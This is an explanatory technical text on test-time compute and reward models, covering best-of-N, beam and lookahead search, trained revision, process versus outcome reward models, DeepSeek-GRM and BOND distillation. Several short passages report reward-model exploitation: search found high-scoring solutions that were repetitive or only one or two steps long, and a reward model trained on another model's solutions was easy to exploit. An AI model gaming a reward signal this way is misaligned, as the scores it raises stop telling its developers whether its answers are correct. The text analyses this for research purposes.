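Best-of-N uses as much compute on a response that goes wrong in its first line as on one that succeeds. Guided search is designed to drop bad responses early, using a process reward model that scores each step. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared several versions of guided search on competition mathematics, using a PaLM 2 model from Google. Their process reward model was trained to predict how often sampled continuations from a given step reached the right answer.

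One version was beam search. With a budget of 16 candidates and a beam width of 4, it works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 possible first steps.
2. The process reward model scores them, and the system keeps the best four.
3. The policy writes four possible next steps for each survivor, making 16 candidates again.
4. The system repeats the scoring and pruning until the solutions are complete or it has run 40 rounds.
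5. A score-weighted vote chooses the final answer.

In lookahead search, the policy generates up to k more steps from the step being judged, and the system judges that step by the reward model's score at the point the policy reaches. This should make the judgement more accurate, but the researchers counted it as using k + 1 times as much compute as ordinary beam search.

With small compute budgets, beam search clearly beat best-of-N. With larger ones, up to 256 candidates, its advantage shrank and it often did worse. Lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods with the same amount of compute. The researchers attribute this to exploitation of the reward model. In some cases, search found high-scoring solutions that ended in repetitive, low-content steps or were only one or two steps long.

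The effect of beam search depended on question difficulty. On easy questions, more search lowered accuracy. The reward model already scored ordinary answers mostly correctly, so further search mainly found answers that it wrongly scored highly. On moderately hard questions, where the policy seldom reached the right answer on its own, beam search consistently beat best-of-N. On the hardest fifth of questions, no method made much progress.

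Guided search relies on the reward model more heavily than best-of-N does, because it uses the scores repeatedly to decide what the policy generates next, while best-of-N uses them only once, after the policy has finished. A small bias in the step scores can therefore influence the whole solution.

### Revision

A system can also ask the policy to improve its earlier answer. Feedback may come from the policy's own critique, another model or a failed test. Snell and colleagues note that prompting the models of the time to correct their own reasoning had largely failed, so they trained a policy to do it. Each training example contained up to four wrong answers to a question, followed by a correct one. The wrong answers were often similar to the correct one, to encourage the policy to edit its earlier attempts instead of starting over.

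The trained policy's answers improved with each revision, even beyond the four it was trained on. However, its training examples never included a correct earlier answer, and it turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision. The system therefore used a reward model or a majority vote to choose among all the versions instead of returning the last one. With either method, a chain of revisions slightly outperformed the same number of independent samples.

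This form of revision uses judging both in training, where known correct answers supply the examples, and at test time, when a reward model can select a version. Current reasoning models do much of their revising inside a single long response, as OpenAI's description of its max setting suggests. The user sees only the final version, so if the model abandons a correct answer, no outside judge can recover it.

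### Dividing computation by difficulty

No method was best for every question, so Snell and colleagues tested a system that chose a method based on the question's difficulty. They drew 2,048 answers to each question, sorted the questions into five difficulty levels by how often the policy was right, and found the best strategy for each level. On the easiest questions, revision worked best when a single chain used the whole budget. Several chains in parallel, which gave the policy more chances to find a new approach, often worked better on harder questions.

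Choosing the strategy this way matched or beat best-of-N in some settings with a quarter of the computation, for example 64 samples instead of 256. Real users' questions don't come with known answers, so the team also estimated difficulty from the reward model's average score. This worked nearly as well with small amounts of computation, but for search some of the benefit disappeared with large amounts. The reward model was therefore also used to decide how much search a question needs. The savings don't include the computation for the 2,048 answers used to estimate difficulty, so a practical system would need a way to estimate it with much less computation.

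The researchers also compared the small model, using extra computation on each question, with a model about 14 times larger that answered each question once. When both used the same total computation, the small model often did better on easy and intermediate questions, especially if it would answer relatively few questions in total. The larger model did better on the hardest questions.

A follow-up, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), reported even larger differences. With the right strategy, a model with 1 billion parameters outscored one with 405 billion on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The best strategy depended on the policy and the process reward model as well as on problem difficulty. Snell and colleagues had also found that a reward model trained on public labels for GPT-4's solutions was easy to exploit when it scored PaLM 2's solutions, even with best-of-N, probably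 because the two models wrote differently. These comparisons cover only mathematics, where a short final answer makes voting possible, and they don't show that a small model can replace a large one in general.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) similarly concludes from the wider literature that longer reasoning doesn't improve results by itself. Extra computation works best when it produces varied and relevant attempts and the system can reliably evaluate or combine them.

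### Parallel modes and several agents

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4*, published in May 2025, gives the clearest description of a laboratory using a reward model to choose among attempts. For its "high compute" coding results, the company sampled several attempts at each software problem, discarded those that broke tests already visible in the project, and used an internal scoring model to pick the best of the rest. This raised Claude Opus 4's score on SWE-bench Verified from 72.5% to 79.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 72.7% to 80.2%. The company didn't report how much of the improvement came from the tests and how much from the scoring model.

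Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* objects that such scores come from a version users couldn't access. Anthropic had also said that the deployed Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't offer parallel sampling. The results show that a scoring model helped in a laboratory, which is weaker evidence than a product that runs one for every customer.

OpenAI sells a pro mode for GPT-5.6 that uses more computation on a request and returns one final answer. The customer pays for all the tokens. OpenAI tells developers that they don't need to ask for several candidate answers in the prompt, but doesn't explain in its guidance how the mode reaches its answer. The mode could use a reward model, a vote or a further pass by the same model.

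OpenAI is more open about its multi-agent mode, ultra, which runs four agents in parallel by default. According to its developer guide, a primary agent divides up the task, the others work on their parts, and the primary agent combines their results. In best-of-N, by contrast, every sample attempts the whole task and the system discards all but one. The primary agent has to judge the other agents' work, but it can combine parts of several results and doesn't have to score each one.

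| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol with ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.8% | 91.9% |
| BrowseComp (finding information on the web) | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| SEC-Bench Pro (demonstrating software vulnerabilities) | 71.2% | 74.3% |

Running agents in parallel raises scores by about two to three points but uses more tokens. OpenAI also reports that parallel agents reach strong results sooner, which may matter more to a user than the higher score.

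### Gains beyond the computation used in training

A policy learns in training how to use extra computation for longer reasoning or teams of agents, so its training may limit how much it can use later. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes gains that stop at the amount of computation the model used per task in training from gains that continue past it, and calls the second kind "compute extrapolation".

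If a model's reasoning never exceeded 100,000 tokens in training, and its answers improve up to that length and then level off, it has only ordinary test-time scaling. If its answers are still improving at a million tokens, it shows compute extrapolation. Tillman believes that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 had only ordinary test-time scaling, and that laboratories began to master compute extrapolation only in the past year, perhaps only in some domains.

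A single very long training task could distort this comparison, because a model learns little from one example. Tillman therefore sets the boundary at C, the amount of computation per task for which 99% of training computation went to tasks that used C or less. Two measures describe how well a method extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of C at which performance stops rising, so a model that improves up to 20 times C has a ceiling of 20. The slope is the gain past C divided by the gain that the earlier trend predicts. If a model scores 60 at C and 70 at ten times C, where the trend predicts 80, the slope at that point is 0.5.

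Majority voting and best-of-N fit this scheme less neatly, because a developer can add them to a finished model that wasn't trained with them. The policy's training sets no maximum number of samples. The policy's most common answer limits majority voting, and the reward model's accuracy limits best-of-N.

Extrapolation is hard for people outside a laboratory to observe because they don't know how much computation a model used per task in training. A user who sees a model improve with a larger budget can't tell whether it has passed C. Tillman argues that this kind of scaling also makes it much harder to test for dangerous capabilities, since a model may be able to do more with a large budget than it did in the test.

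## What kinds of reward model are there, and can they gain from thinking longer?

Reward models differ in what they score and how they produce the score. An outcome reward model scores the finished response, while a process reward model scores each step. Either can be a scalar model, which outputs numbers directly, or a generative model, which writes out an evaluation first. A generative model can use extra computation in the same ways as a policy, by reasoning for longer or by judging the same response several times.

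| Kind | What it returns | Work per response | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar outcome model | One number | One pass over the text | Training, and selection among many samples |
| Scalar process model | One number per step | One pass over the text | Guided search, and selection among short solutions |
| Generative outcome model | A written evaluation and a verdict | Up to thousands of generated tokens, often several times over | Selection, and training if the budget allows |
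| Generative process model | A written check of each step and a verdict | Similar, but it can stop at the first error | Selection and search where step labels are reliable |

### Scalar outcome models

A scalar model reads the prompt and the response and outputs a number from the small layer that replaced its next-token layer. Reading is much faster than writing, because a language model can process all the tokens of an existing text at once but has to generate new tokens one after another. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that their scalar models took 0.0005 seconds per answer, while their generative outcome model took 0.0571 seconds, about 114 times as long.

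At these speeds, scoring 16 answers to find the best one takes 0.008 seconds with the scalar model and 0.9 seconds with the generative one, and either is acceptable to a user. Training requires far more scoring. The 5.3 million responses that DeepSeek sampled to train R1-Zero would take about 44 minutes with the scalar model and 84 hours with the generative one. A laboratory could finish sooner by dividing the work among many GPUs, but it would still have to pay for them.

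Developers train scalar outcome models on one of two kinds of data. With preference pairs, they use the Bradley-Terry loss. With answers labelled right or wrong, they train the model to output the probability r that an answer is correct:

loss = −log r if the answer is correct, −log(1 − r) if it is wrong

A model that gives an answer 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 if the answer is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong. Labels of correct or wrong are easy to get for mathematics and multiple-choice questions, but they don't exist for a summary of the flea post.

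### Process models and their step labels

A process model needs a label for every step of every training solution. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to label the steps of model-written solutions to MATH problems, and OpenAI released the roughly 800,000 labels as a dataset called PRM800K. Their process model picked a correct solution from 1,860 candidates per problem 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome model and 69.6% for a majority vote. For some time afterwards, researchers widely assumed that step scores were better than outcome scores.

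Paying people to label each step is expensive, so later work mostly estimates the labels by sampling continuations. The developer cuts a solution off after a step, has a policy finish it several times, and counts how many continuations reach the right answer. If six of eight do, the step is labelled 0.75, or just counted as good. A ten-step solution with eight continuations per step requires 80 extra samples but no human labour. Snell and colleagues trained the process reward model for their search experiments this way.

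This method measures how promising a partial solution is, which can differ from whether its latest step is correct. A wrong step may get a good label because a strong policy recovers from it, and a correct step may get a poor label because it leads into a difficult calculation. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, argue that this makes the error hard to locate, and that the labels also depend on which policy wrote the continuations. The objection matters less for guided search, which has to identify the partial solutions worth continuing.

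Another option is to show a language model the correct answer and ask it to find the first bad step. *VersaPRM* (2025) found that existing process models, mostly trained on mathematics, did poorly in other fields, and introduced one trained on synthetic data from many fields. Lee and colleagues reused its training solutions, whose steps Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had labelled.

To compare whole solutions, the system has to combine each solution's step scores into one number. Suppose a four-step solution scores 0.95, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9. The average is 0.79, the last score is 0.9, the minimum is 0.4 and the product is 0.31. One bad step is enough to make the minimum and the product low, but the average can stay high.

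### Generative models

In the generative models that Lee and colleagues tested, the written evaluation ends with the question of whether the answer is correct, and the score comes from the probabilities of the two possible next words:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75. The system can sample several evaluations of the same answer and average their scores. Scores of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.65, so one mistaken evaluation distorts the result less than it would alone.

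Any capable language model can do this job without special training, though training usually helps. Lee and colleagues created training examples by having QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, write evaluations of answers already labeled as correct or incorrect. They kept only the evaluations whose verdicts matched the labels, a procedure called consensus filtering, and trained their judges to imitate those evaluations.

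On mathematics problems, both generative judges became more accurate as they sampled more evaluations per answer. With only a few evaluations, the generative process model was sometimes less accurate than the scalar models, even though it needed more compute.

### DeepSeek-GRM

DeepSeek-GRM, which researchers at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University introduced in April 2025, applies test-time scaling to a judge for general questions, including those without a checkable answer. The main version has 27 billion parameters and is based on Google's Gemma 2. The model reads a prompt with one or more responses, writes principles for judging responses to that prompt, critiques each response against them, and scores each from 1 to 10.

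For the flea post, the judge might write that a good summary must say which treatment still works and should mention the owner's worry about side effects, with more weight on the treatment. These principles are much like a rubric, except that no expert has to prepare them. If the judge chooses bad principles, even a careful critique will lead to a bad score.

The researchers trained the judge in two stages, which they call self-principled critique tuning:

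1. The model judges each training example several times. The researchers discard outputs whose scores disagree with the known preference, along with examples that the model gets right every time, which are too easy to teach it much. The model learns to imitate the remaining outputs.
2. The model then practises through reinforcement learning with GRPO. A rule gives it +1 if its scores identify the response known to be best, and −1 if they don't. A large KL penalty helps keep the outputs in the right format and limits bias.

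Training reinforces principles that tend to lead the judge to the right choice, without anyone labeling the principles themselves. The judge learns from a reward based on whether its choice matches the recorded preference. This reward is verifiable even when the question itself has no verifiable answer.

At test time, the system runs the judge several times on the same responses, shuffling their order, and adds up the scores. Each run may produce different principles, so the total reflects several views of what matters for the prompt. Adding scores also allows finer distinctions. One run gives a whole number from 1 to 10, so ties are common, while the total of 32 runs can be any whole number from 32 to 320.

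Some runs are poor, and a second reward model, the meta reward model, filters them out. It is a scalar model trained to predict whether a set of principles and critiques led to the right preference. The system keeps the half of the runs that it rates highest and adds up only their scores. Suppose the judge runs four times on the two summaries of the flea post:

| Run | Score for Summary A | Score for Summary B | Meta reward model's rating of the run |
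|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 0.4 |

Summary A wins by 26 to 24 across all four runs because of its high score in run 2, but Summary B wins by 14 to 11 if only runs 1 and 3 count.

The researchers tested the judge on several benchmarks that measure its agreement with known preferences or correct answers. A single run averaged 69.9%. Adding up the scores from 32 runs raised the average to 71.0%, and filtering those runs raised it to 72.8%. On one of the benchmarks, 32 runs of the 27-billion-parameter judge performed about as well as one run of a 671-billion-parameter judge.

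So 31 extra runs added 1.1 points, and a better way of combining them added another 1.8.

These gains can help both in training and at test time, because the extra computation makes the score itself more accurate, which gives a policy a better training signal and helps best-of-N pick a better answer. Training needs far more critiques, though. A user choosing among a few answers can easily generate 32 critiques of each, but doing the same for all of R1-Zero's training responses, one at a time, would take about 170 million. Judging several responses in one run reduces that number, but DeepSeek-GRM's developers still named the model's speed as an obstacle to large-scale reinforcement learning. They also found that it trailed scalar models on some tasks with verifiable answers.

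A developer can avoid most of this computation by using the slow judge once, to label training data for a fast one. DeepSeek did something close to this when it labelled the helpfulness data for R1. The policy then benefits from repeated judging while each response needs only a single scoring pass, although the fast model may not learn everything the slow one can detect.

### Are step scores better outside mathematics?

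Most of the evidence for process models came from mathematics, where steps are short and people can check them. Lee and colleagues ran the first comparison of all four kinds of judge across many fields. They trained each kind on the same 5,750 questions from MMLU-Pro, which cover 14 subjects from law to engineering and have up to ten answer options. The main judges started from the same 14-billion-parameter model. Each judge then chose among 16 answers to each of about 2,000 new questions. Five different policies wrote the answers.

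| Policy (% correct) | One answer | Majority vote | Scalar outcome | Scalar process | Generative outcome | Generative process | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 40.4 | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 83.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3 | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 | 85.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.4 | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0 | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 | 84.2 |
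| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.9 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 | 90.2 |

The generative outcome model scored highest with every policy, by two to five points. The two scalar models were almost level, so step labels brought no clear benefit. Lee and colleagues conclude that the generative process model isn't competitive, which is a little harsh. It came last of the four models with three policies, but beat both scalar models with the other two policies, including the strongest policy. With the 70-billion-parameter policy, which is five times their size, the scalar models barely improved on a majority vote.

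In the same study's mathematics tests, the scalar process model beat the scalar outcome model, which is the traditional result, but the generative outcome model was slightly ahead of the generative process model. The outcome models in these tests learned from PRM800K's human step labels, combined into one label per solution, so their training data was unusually good.

One explanation for the difference is that small errors add up over a long solution. Suppose a process model wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, and a single flag is enough to reject a solution. A correct solution with five steps survives 90% of the time, but one with 30 steps survives only 55% of the time. Lee and colleagues derive a general version of this. If T is the number of steps and the error is the gap between the logarithms of the predicted and true chances of success, then for a scalar process model

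average squared error ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) · T

Here σ² is the minimum average variance of the errors per step, errors more than k steps apart are unrelated, and ρ limits how strongly nearby errors can cancel out. If σ² is larger than 2kρ, the bound grows in proportion to the length of the solution. The limit derived for outcome models doesn't depend on length.

The proof is weaker support than it looks, because the outcome model's limit is independent of length only under the assumption that the variance of the model's error is too. The derivation for process models also multiplies the step scores, while the main experiments used the lowest one. The measurements are more persuasive. As solutions got longer, both process models became much less accurate than the outcome models at telling right answers from wrong ones. The generative process model also tended to gain less over a majority vote in subjects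 with longer solutions (a correlation of −0.61). For the scalar process model, this correlation was close to zero, so length doesn't explain its results as well.

Process models also usually learn to treat everything after the first error as wrong, even though a model can correct its mistake and still reach the right answer. Such solutions made up 15.3% of ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions in which people have marked the first error. Process models were especially poor at judging them, and larger process models did worse than smaller ones, perhaps because they had learned the rule more thoroughly. Scoring a solution by its last step instead of its worst didn't improve results on MMLU-Pro overall.

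Lee and colleagues also tested whether the outcome models were just recognising correct final answers. When they replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, the outcome models' accuracy dropped sharply. So an outcome model can learn to use the reasoning steps even though its training labels cover only the final answer.

The quality of the step labels matters too. When the researchers flipped some of PRM800K's labels at random, the scalar process model's accuracy fell steeply. The generative process model's accuracy fell less, but outside mathematics it had a different weakness, which came from consensus filtering. The filter keeps a written evaluation only if it matches every step label up to the first error, so evaluations of long solutions are more likely to fail. Only 28% of the evaluations passed, compared with 51% for the outcome model, and most of those were of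 shorter solutions than the ones in the test.

It isn't clear how much of the damage the filter caused. A looser filter raised the survival rate to 45.5% and reduced the length mismatch by about a third, but best-of-16 accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B rose by only about half a point. None of the judges was trained with the kind of reinforcement learning used for DeepSeek-GRM, which rewards a judge for its own verdicts and doesn't need filtered examples to imitate. The ranking might change with judges trained that way.

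### Step scores without step labels

Jia and colleagues make a newer case for process models. If poor step labels are the problem, a developer could learn the step scores from final answers alone. Their method assumes that a solution is wrong if any of its steps is wrong.

The model reads a solution and predicts, after each step, the probability p that an error has already occurred. The method combines these predictions into one for the whole solution, and training compares that with whether the final answer was right. The obvious way to combine them is to take the largest, but when the researchers tried this, the model learned to make a meaningful prediction only after the last step. It had turned into an outcome model. They therefore used a weighted average:

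P(solution is wrong) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_T p_T, with each weight proportional to e^(p/α)

Every step gets some weight, and steps with a higher predicted chance of error get more. Suppose the predictions for three steps are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. A plain average is 0.37. The weighted average is 0.52 with α at 1, and 0.87 with α at 0.2, which is close to the maximum. The smaller α is, the more the training signal is concentrated on the steps with the highest predicted chance of error.

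With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method reached an average F1 score of 40.2 for locating the first error on ProcessBench. The best competing method, which needed sampled continuations to estimate where errors began, scored 38.1. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the gap was wider, 37.6 to 30.9. The researchers chose α using one of ProcessBench's four parts, which may have raised the method's scores slightly, but the larger model's lead came partly from the other three parts.

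The process model also helped select answers. The table gives the accuracy on MATH-500 when choosing among 64 solutions:

| Policy | One answer | Majority vote | Best rival process model | Jia and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 9%–10% | 22.8% | 33.6% | 35.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.6% | 63.2% | 66.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.8% | 70.6% | 70.4% | 71.4% |

These results show that a process model can learn useful step scores without human step labels. They don't refute Lee and colleagues, because the experiments cover only mathematics and the selection test didn't include an outcome model. The method also relies on the assumption that a correct answer means every step was correct, which fails when a model reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their model still performs worse than process models trained on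 human step labels.

There is some evidence that step scoring transfers between similar subjects. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, found that process models trained on mathematics did about as well on programming as those trained on programming. Steps in both subjects are definitely right or wrong, so this is weak evidence about law or medicine. For such fields, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextPRM*, propose training a process model on how well the steps fit together instead of on the facts of each subject.

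On present evidence, a generative outcome model is the safer choice for selecting finished answers across many fields. However, guided search must score unfinished solutions, which an outcome model trained only on finished ones may do badly.

### Making judgement cheaper

A generative process model needs a lot of compute for a large batch, because the compute rises with both the number of solutions and their length. Checking 64 solutions of ten steps each can mean writing as many as 640 checks, before any are repeated.

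*GICA* (Amiri et al.) reduces the number of checks by treating selection as a bandit problem, in which a gambler facing a row of slot machines tries to find the best ones with few plays. The system checks some steps, updates its estimates of which solutions are best, and uses them to decide what to check next. It also shares information between related steps, so a check on one solution can inform its estimate of another.

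On three mathematics benchmarks, GICA matched the accuracy of checking everything. It used 4.6 times fewer calls to the judge than competing bandit methods and ran 4.5 times faster. The method suits best-of-N, where the system only has to find the top few solutions and can stop examining weak ones early. It would help less in GRPO training, which needs a score for every response in a group, including the weak ones.

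Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, save computation by scoring answers from the policy's own hidden states instead of having a second language model read them. A hidden state is the long list of numbers a policy computes at every token as it writes, and earlier research had found signs in these numbers of whether an answer was likely to be correct. A small network with about 2 million parameters takes the sequence of hidden states from the end of each reasoning step and outputs one score. To train it, Li and Zhu sampled 64 solutions to each problem, labelled them by their final answers, and taught the network to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones.

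In tests with four Qwen3 models on four mathematics benchmarks, the judge chose the best of eight solutions. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, it matched or beat a judge with 55 million parameters that read only the text. It nearly equalled a process reward model with 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but the larger model stayed ahead on harder problems, especially those from AIME.

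Most of this performance comes from the hidden states. When Li and Zhu gave the verifier only text, it ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one to the same problem about 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

A judge like this needs access to the policy's hidden states, which companies that sell models through an online service don't normally provide. It also depends on one particular policy, which Li and Zhu kept fixed. Reinforcement learning changes a policy's hidden states, so a developer using such a judge as a training reward would probably have to keep retraining it.

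## How does training on a reward model differ from selecting with it?

Reinforcement learning and best-of-N both make the user more likely to see responses that the reward model scores highly. They differ mainly in how much compute they use and how far they can move from the original policy.

### The ideal trained policy

The RLHF objective has an exact solution for each prompt. Written as a sum over all possible responses y, the objective is

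Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))]

Define a new distribution π* by multiplying every starting probability by exp(r(y)/β), then dividing by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Rearranging this definition gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. If we substitute this for r(y), the π₀ terms cancel and the objective becomes

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

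The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π*, the starting policy reweighted by exp(reward/β).

When β is 1, an extra point of reward multiplies a response's probability by 2.7 relative to the others. When β is 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used, an extra tenth of a point multiplies it by 7.4, and a full point multiplies it by about 485 million.

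Sampling from π* directly isn't practical, because choosing even one token would require a sum over every possible continuation of the response (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*). Reinforcement learning instead moves the model towards π* in many small updates, and may stop well short of it.

### The best-of-N distribution

Best-of-N has an exact formula too. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that if no two responses have the same score, the probability of returning response y is

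F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

Here F(y) is the chance that a single sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores lower.

Suppose a policy can give only three responses to a prompt:

| Response | Starting probability | Reward | Reweighted with β = 1 | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

Reweighting multiplies the starting probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, then divides by the total of 2.79. Best-of-4 returns A only if all four samples are A, which has probability 0.5⁴, or 0.06. All four are either A or B with probability 0.8⁴, or 0.41, so best-of-4 returns B with probability 0.41 − 0.06, or 0.35, and C with the remaining 0.59.

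The average reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35 with reweighting and to 1.53 with best-of-4. Best-of-4 also moves further from the starting policy, with a KL divergence of 0.56 compared with 0.32 for reweighting. Lowering β to about 0.72 gives the reweighted policy the same KL divergence as best-of-4 and an average reward of 1.55. This is the highest average reward possible at that KL divergence, so best-of-4 is very close to the optimum here.

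*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that training on a reward model and best-of-N selection become equivalent as responses get longer. The proof assumes that tokens are independent and that the reward is a sum over tokens. Neither assumption holds for real language models, so the result helps explain why best-of-N performs well but doesn't guarantee that it will.

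Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, while the reweighted policy also depends on their size. If C's reward were 20 instead of 2, the reweighted policy would return C almost every time, but the best-of-4 column wouldn't change. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) show that best-of-N is the ideal RLHF policy for a different reward, with β equal to 1/(N − 1). That reward is roughly the logarithm of the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than the given response. Moving from the 10th percentile to the 50th adds 1.61 to this reward, but moving from the 50th to the 90th adds only 0.59. Best-of-N therefore does more to avoid bad responses than to find exceptional ones. The researchers conjecture that this makes errors in the reward model harder to exploit.

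### How far best-of-N moves

The usual formula for the KL divergence between best-of-N and the starting policy is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

This formula gives 0.64 nats for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 3.17 for N = 64 (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It overstates the KL divergence whenever the policy can produce the same response twice. In the three-response example, the true value was 0.56, not 0.64, although no scores were tied. If a policy has two equally likely responses, the KL divergence cannot exceed 0.69, however large N is.

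For long responses, the error is usually negligible. If no response has a probability above one in a million, their results imply that the formula is off by at most 0.008 for N = 64.

The distance between best-of-N's output distribution and the starting policy grows slowly with N. Stiennon and colleagues' larger policy reached a KL divergence of 14 through reinforcement learning, and best-of-N would need about 3.3 million samples per question to move as far. Training can move much further from the starting policy, although it tends to need a larger KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain in reward.

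### What each method can and can't change

Best-of-N can multiply a response's probability by at most N. If the policy writes a particular response once in 100,000 attempts, best-of-64 will return it at most 0.064% of the time. Best-of-N cannot return a response that the policy never samples, however highly the reward model would score it.

Training has no such limit per question, because it can make a rare response common if the policy produces it occasionally. Since the same parameters produce the responses to every prompt, a policy that learns to report treatments accurately in one summary may also do so in others. Sharing parameters can also spread bad habits to new prompts or erase earlier knowledge.

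Selection is easier to adjust than a trained policy. A developer can use a different reward model for one customer, raise N for an important question or turn selection off. A trained policy needs a new training run for each value of β. Khalaf and colleagues propose best-of-Poisson, a method for getting similar control without training. For each question, it draws a number from a Poisson distribution and adds one to get N, so there is always at least one sample. When the rewards are uniformly distributed, the result differs from the reweighted policy with the same average reward by less than 0.01 nats.

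*What should post-training optimize?* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) notes that training normally raises the average reward, while best-of-N depends on the highest rewards. It proposes a training method for models that will be used with best-of-N.

### When training pays for itself

Suppose that training costs T and that a single response from the trained policy is as good as the one best-of-N would select from the original. If generating a response costs g and scoring it costs s, best-of-N adds N − 1 generations and N scorings to each question. Training becomes cheaper after this many questions:

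break-even = T / ((N − 1) · g + N · s)

For a realistic T, *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training an open model with 120 billion parameters for 50 steps, with 512 responses per step, costs about $500. The table assumes that each response costs one cent to generate, plus a tenth of a cent to score with a scalar reward model or one cent with a generative one.

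| N | Reward model | Extra cost per question | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Scalar | $0.034 | about 14,700 questions |
| 16 | Scalar | $0.166 | about 3,000 questions |
| 16 | Generative | $0.310 | about 1,600 questions |
| 64 | Scalar | $0.694 | about 720 questions |

A popular chatbot would reach any of these break-even points in minutes. Even if training cost $100,000, the break-even point for 16 samples and a scalar reward model would be only about 600,000 questions. A company that asks a few hundred difficult questions a year would do better to select with the reward model than to train on it.

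The result depends heavily on the assumption that both methods produce outputs of equal quality. If the trained policy only matches best-of-4, the first row applies, even if the company would otherwise have used 16 samples. The formula leaves out the reward model because both methods need one.

### Fine-tuning on selected samples

A developer can also use best-of-N to produce training data. Ordinary supervised training on the selected responses makes the policy more likely to write them, so users get some of the benefit of best-of-N from a single sample. RAFT, published in 2023, worked this way, and Meta used a similar method for Llama 2 the same year.

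Fine-tuning on selected samples is simple, but it can leave the policy's probability spread too widely. It minimises KL(π_BoN ‖ π), where π_BoN is the distribution of best-of-N's outputs and π is the policy. This divergence is large if the policy gives a low probability to any response best-of-N might return, but it penalises the policy less for giving probability to responses that best-of-N would reject.

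Swapping the two distributions gives KL(π ‖ π_BoN), which penalises the policy for generating responses that best-of-N would rarely return. Minimising it can cause the opposite problem, where the policy produces too few kinds of response.

### Imitating best-of-N

Google DeepMind's best-of-N distillation (BOND), introduced in 2024, minimises a weighted average of the two divergences. Sessa and colleagues tested it on summaries of news articles with N = 8. Weighting the divergences equally brought the policy closer to best-of-8 on both. It also raised the responses' reward ranks about as much as minimising KL(π ‖ π_BoN) alone, while fine-tuning on selected samples raised them less.

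Imitating best-of-64 directly would require drawing many samples for every training prompt. BOND avoids this by imitating best-of-2 repeatedly. Taking the best of two samples from a policy that already matches best-of-2 is equivalent to best-of-4, so six rounds reach best-of-64.

The practical version, J-BOND, keeps an "anchor", a copy of the policy that slowly follows it during training. For each prompt:

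1. The anchor writes two responses, and the policy writes one.
2. The policy learns to imitate whichever of the anchor's responses scores higher.
3. If the policy's own response scores lower than both of them, it receives a reward of −log 16, or about −2.77. Otherwise it receives 0.
4. The anchor moves slightly towards the updated policy.

The reward for losing to both anchor responses is −2.77 because a response of median quality loses to both a quarter of the time. Its average reward is then −2.77/4, or −0.69, which is log 0.5, the reward it should get under the percentile formula for best-of-N.

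The researchers compared J-BOND with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on Gemma 7B, an open Google model. J-BOND earned more reward at a given KL divergence than the standard algorithm did at any of four settings of β, and it didn't require choosing β in advance. The comparison measured reward with the same reward model that supplied the training signal, so it is weak evidence about true reward. Google used J-BOND to train its Gemma 1.1 models, and the 7-billion-parameter version beat a similar-sized Mistral model on instruction following and safety, but the two models differed in much more than this algorithm.

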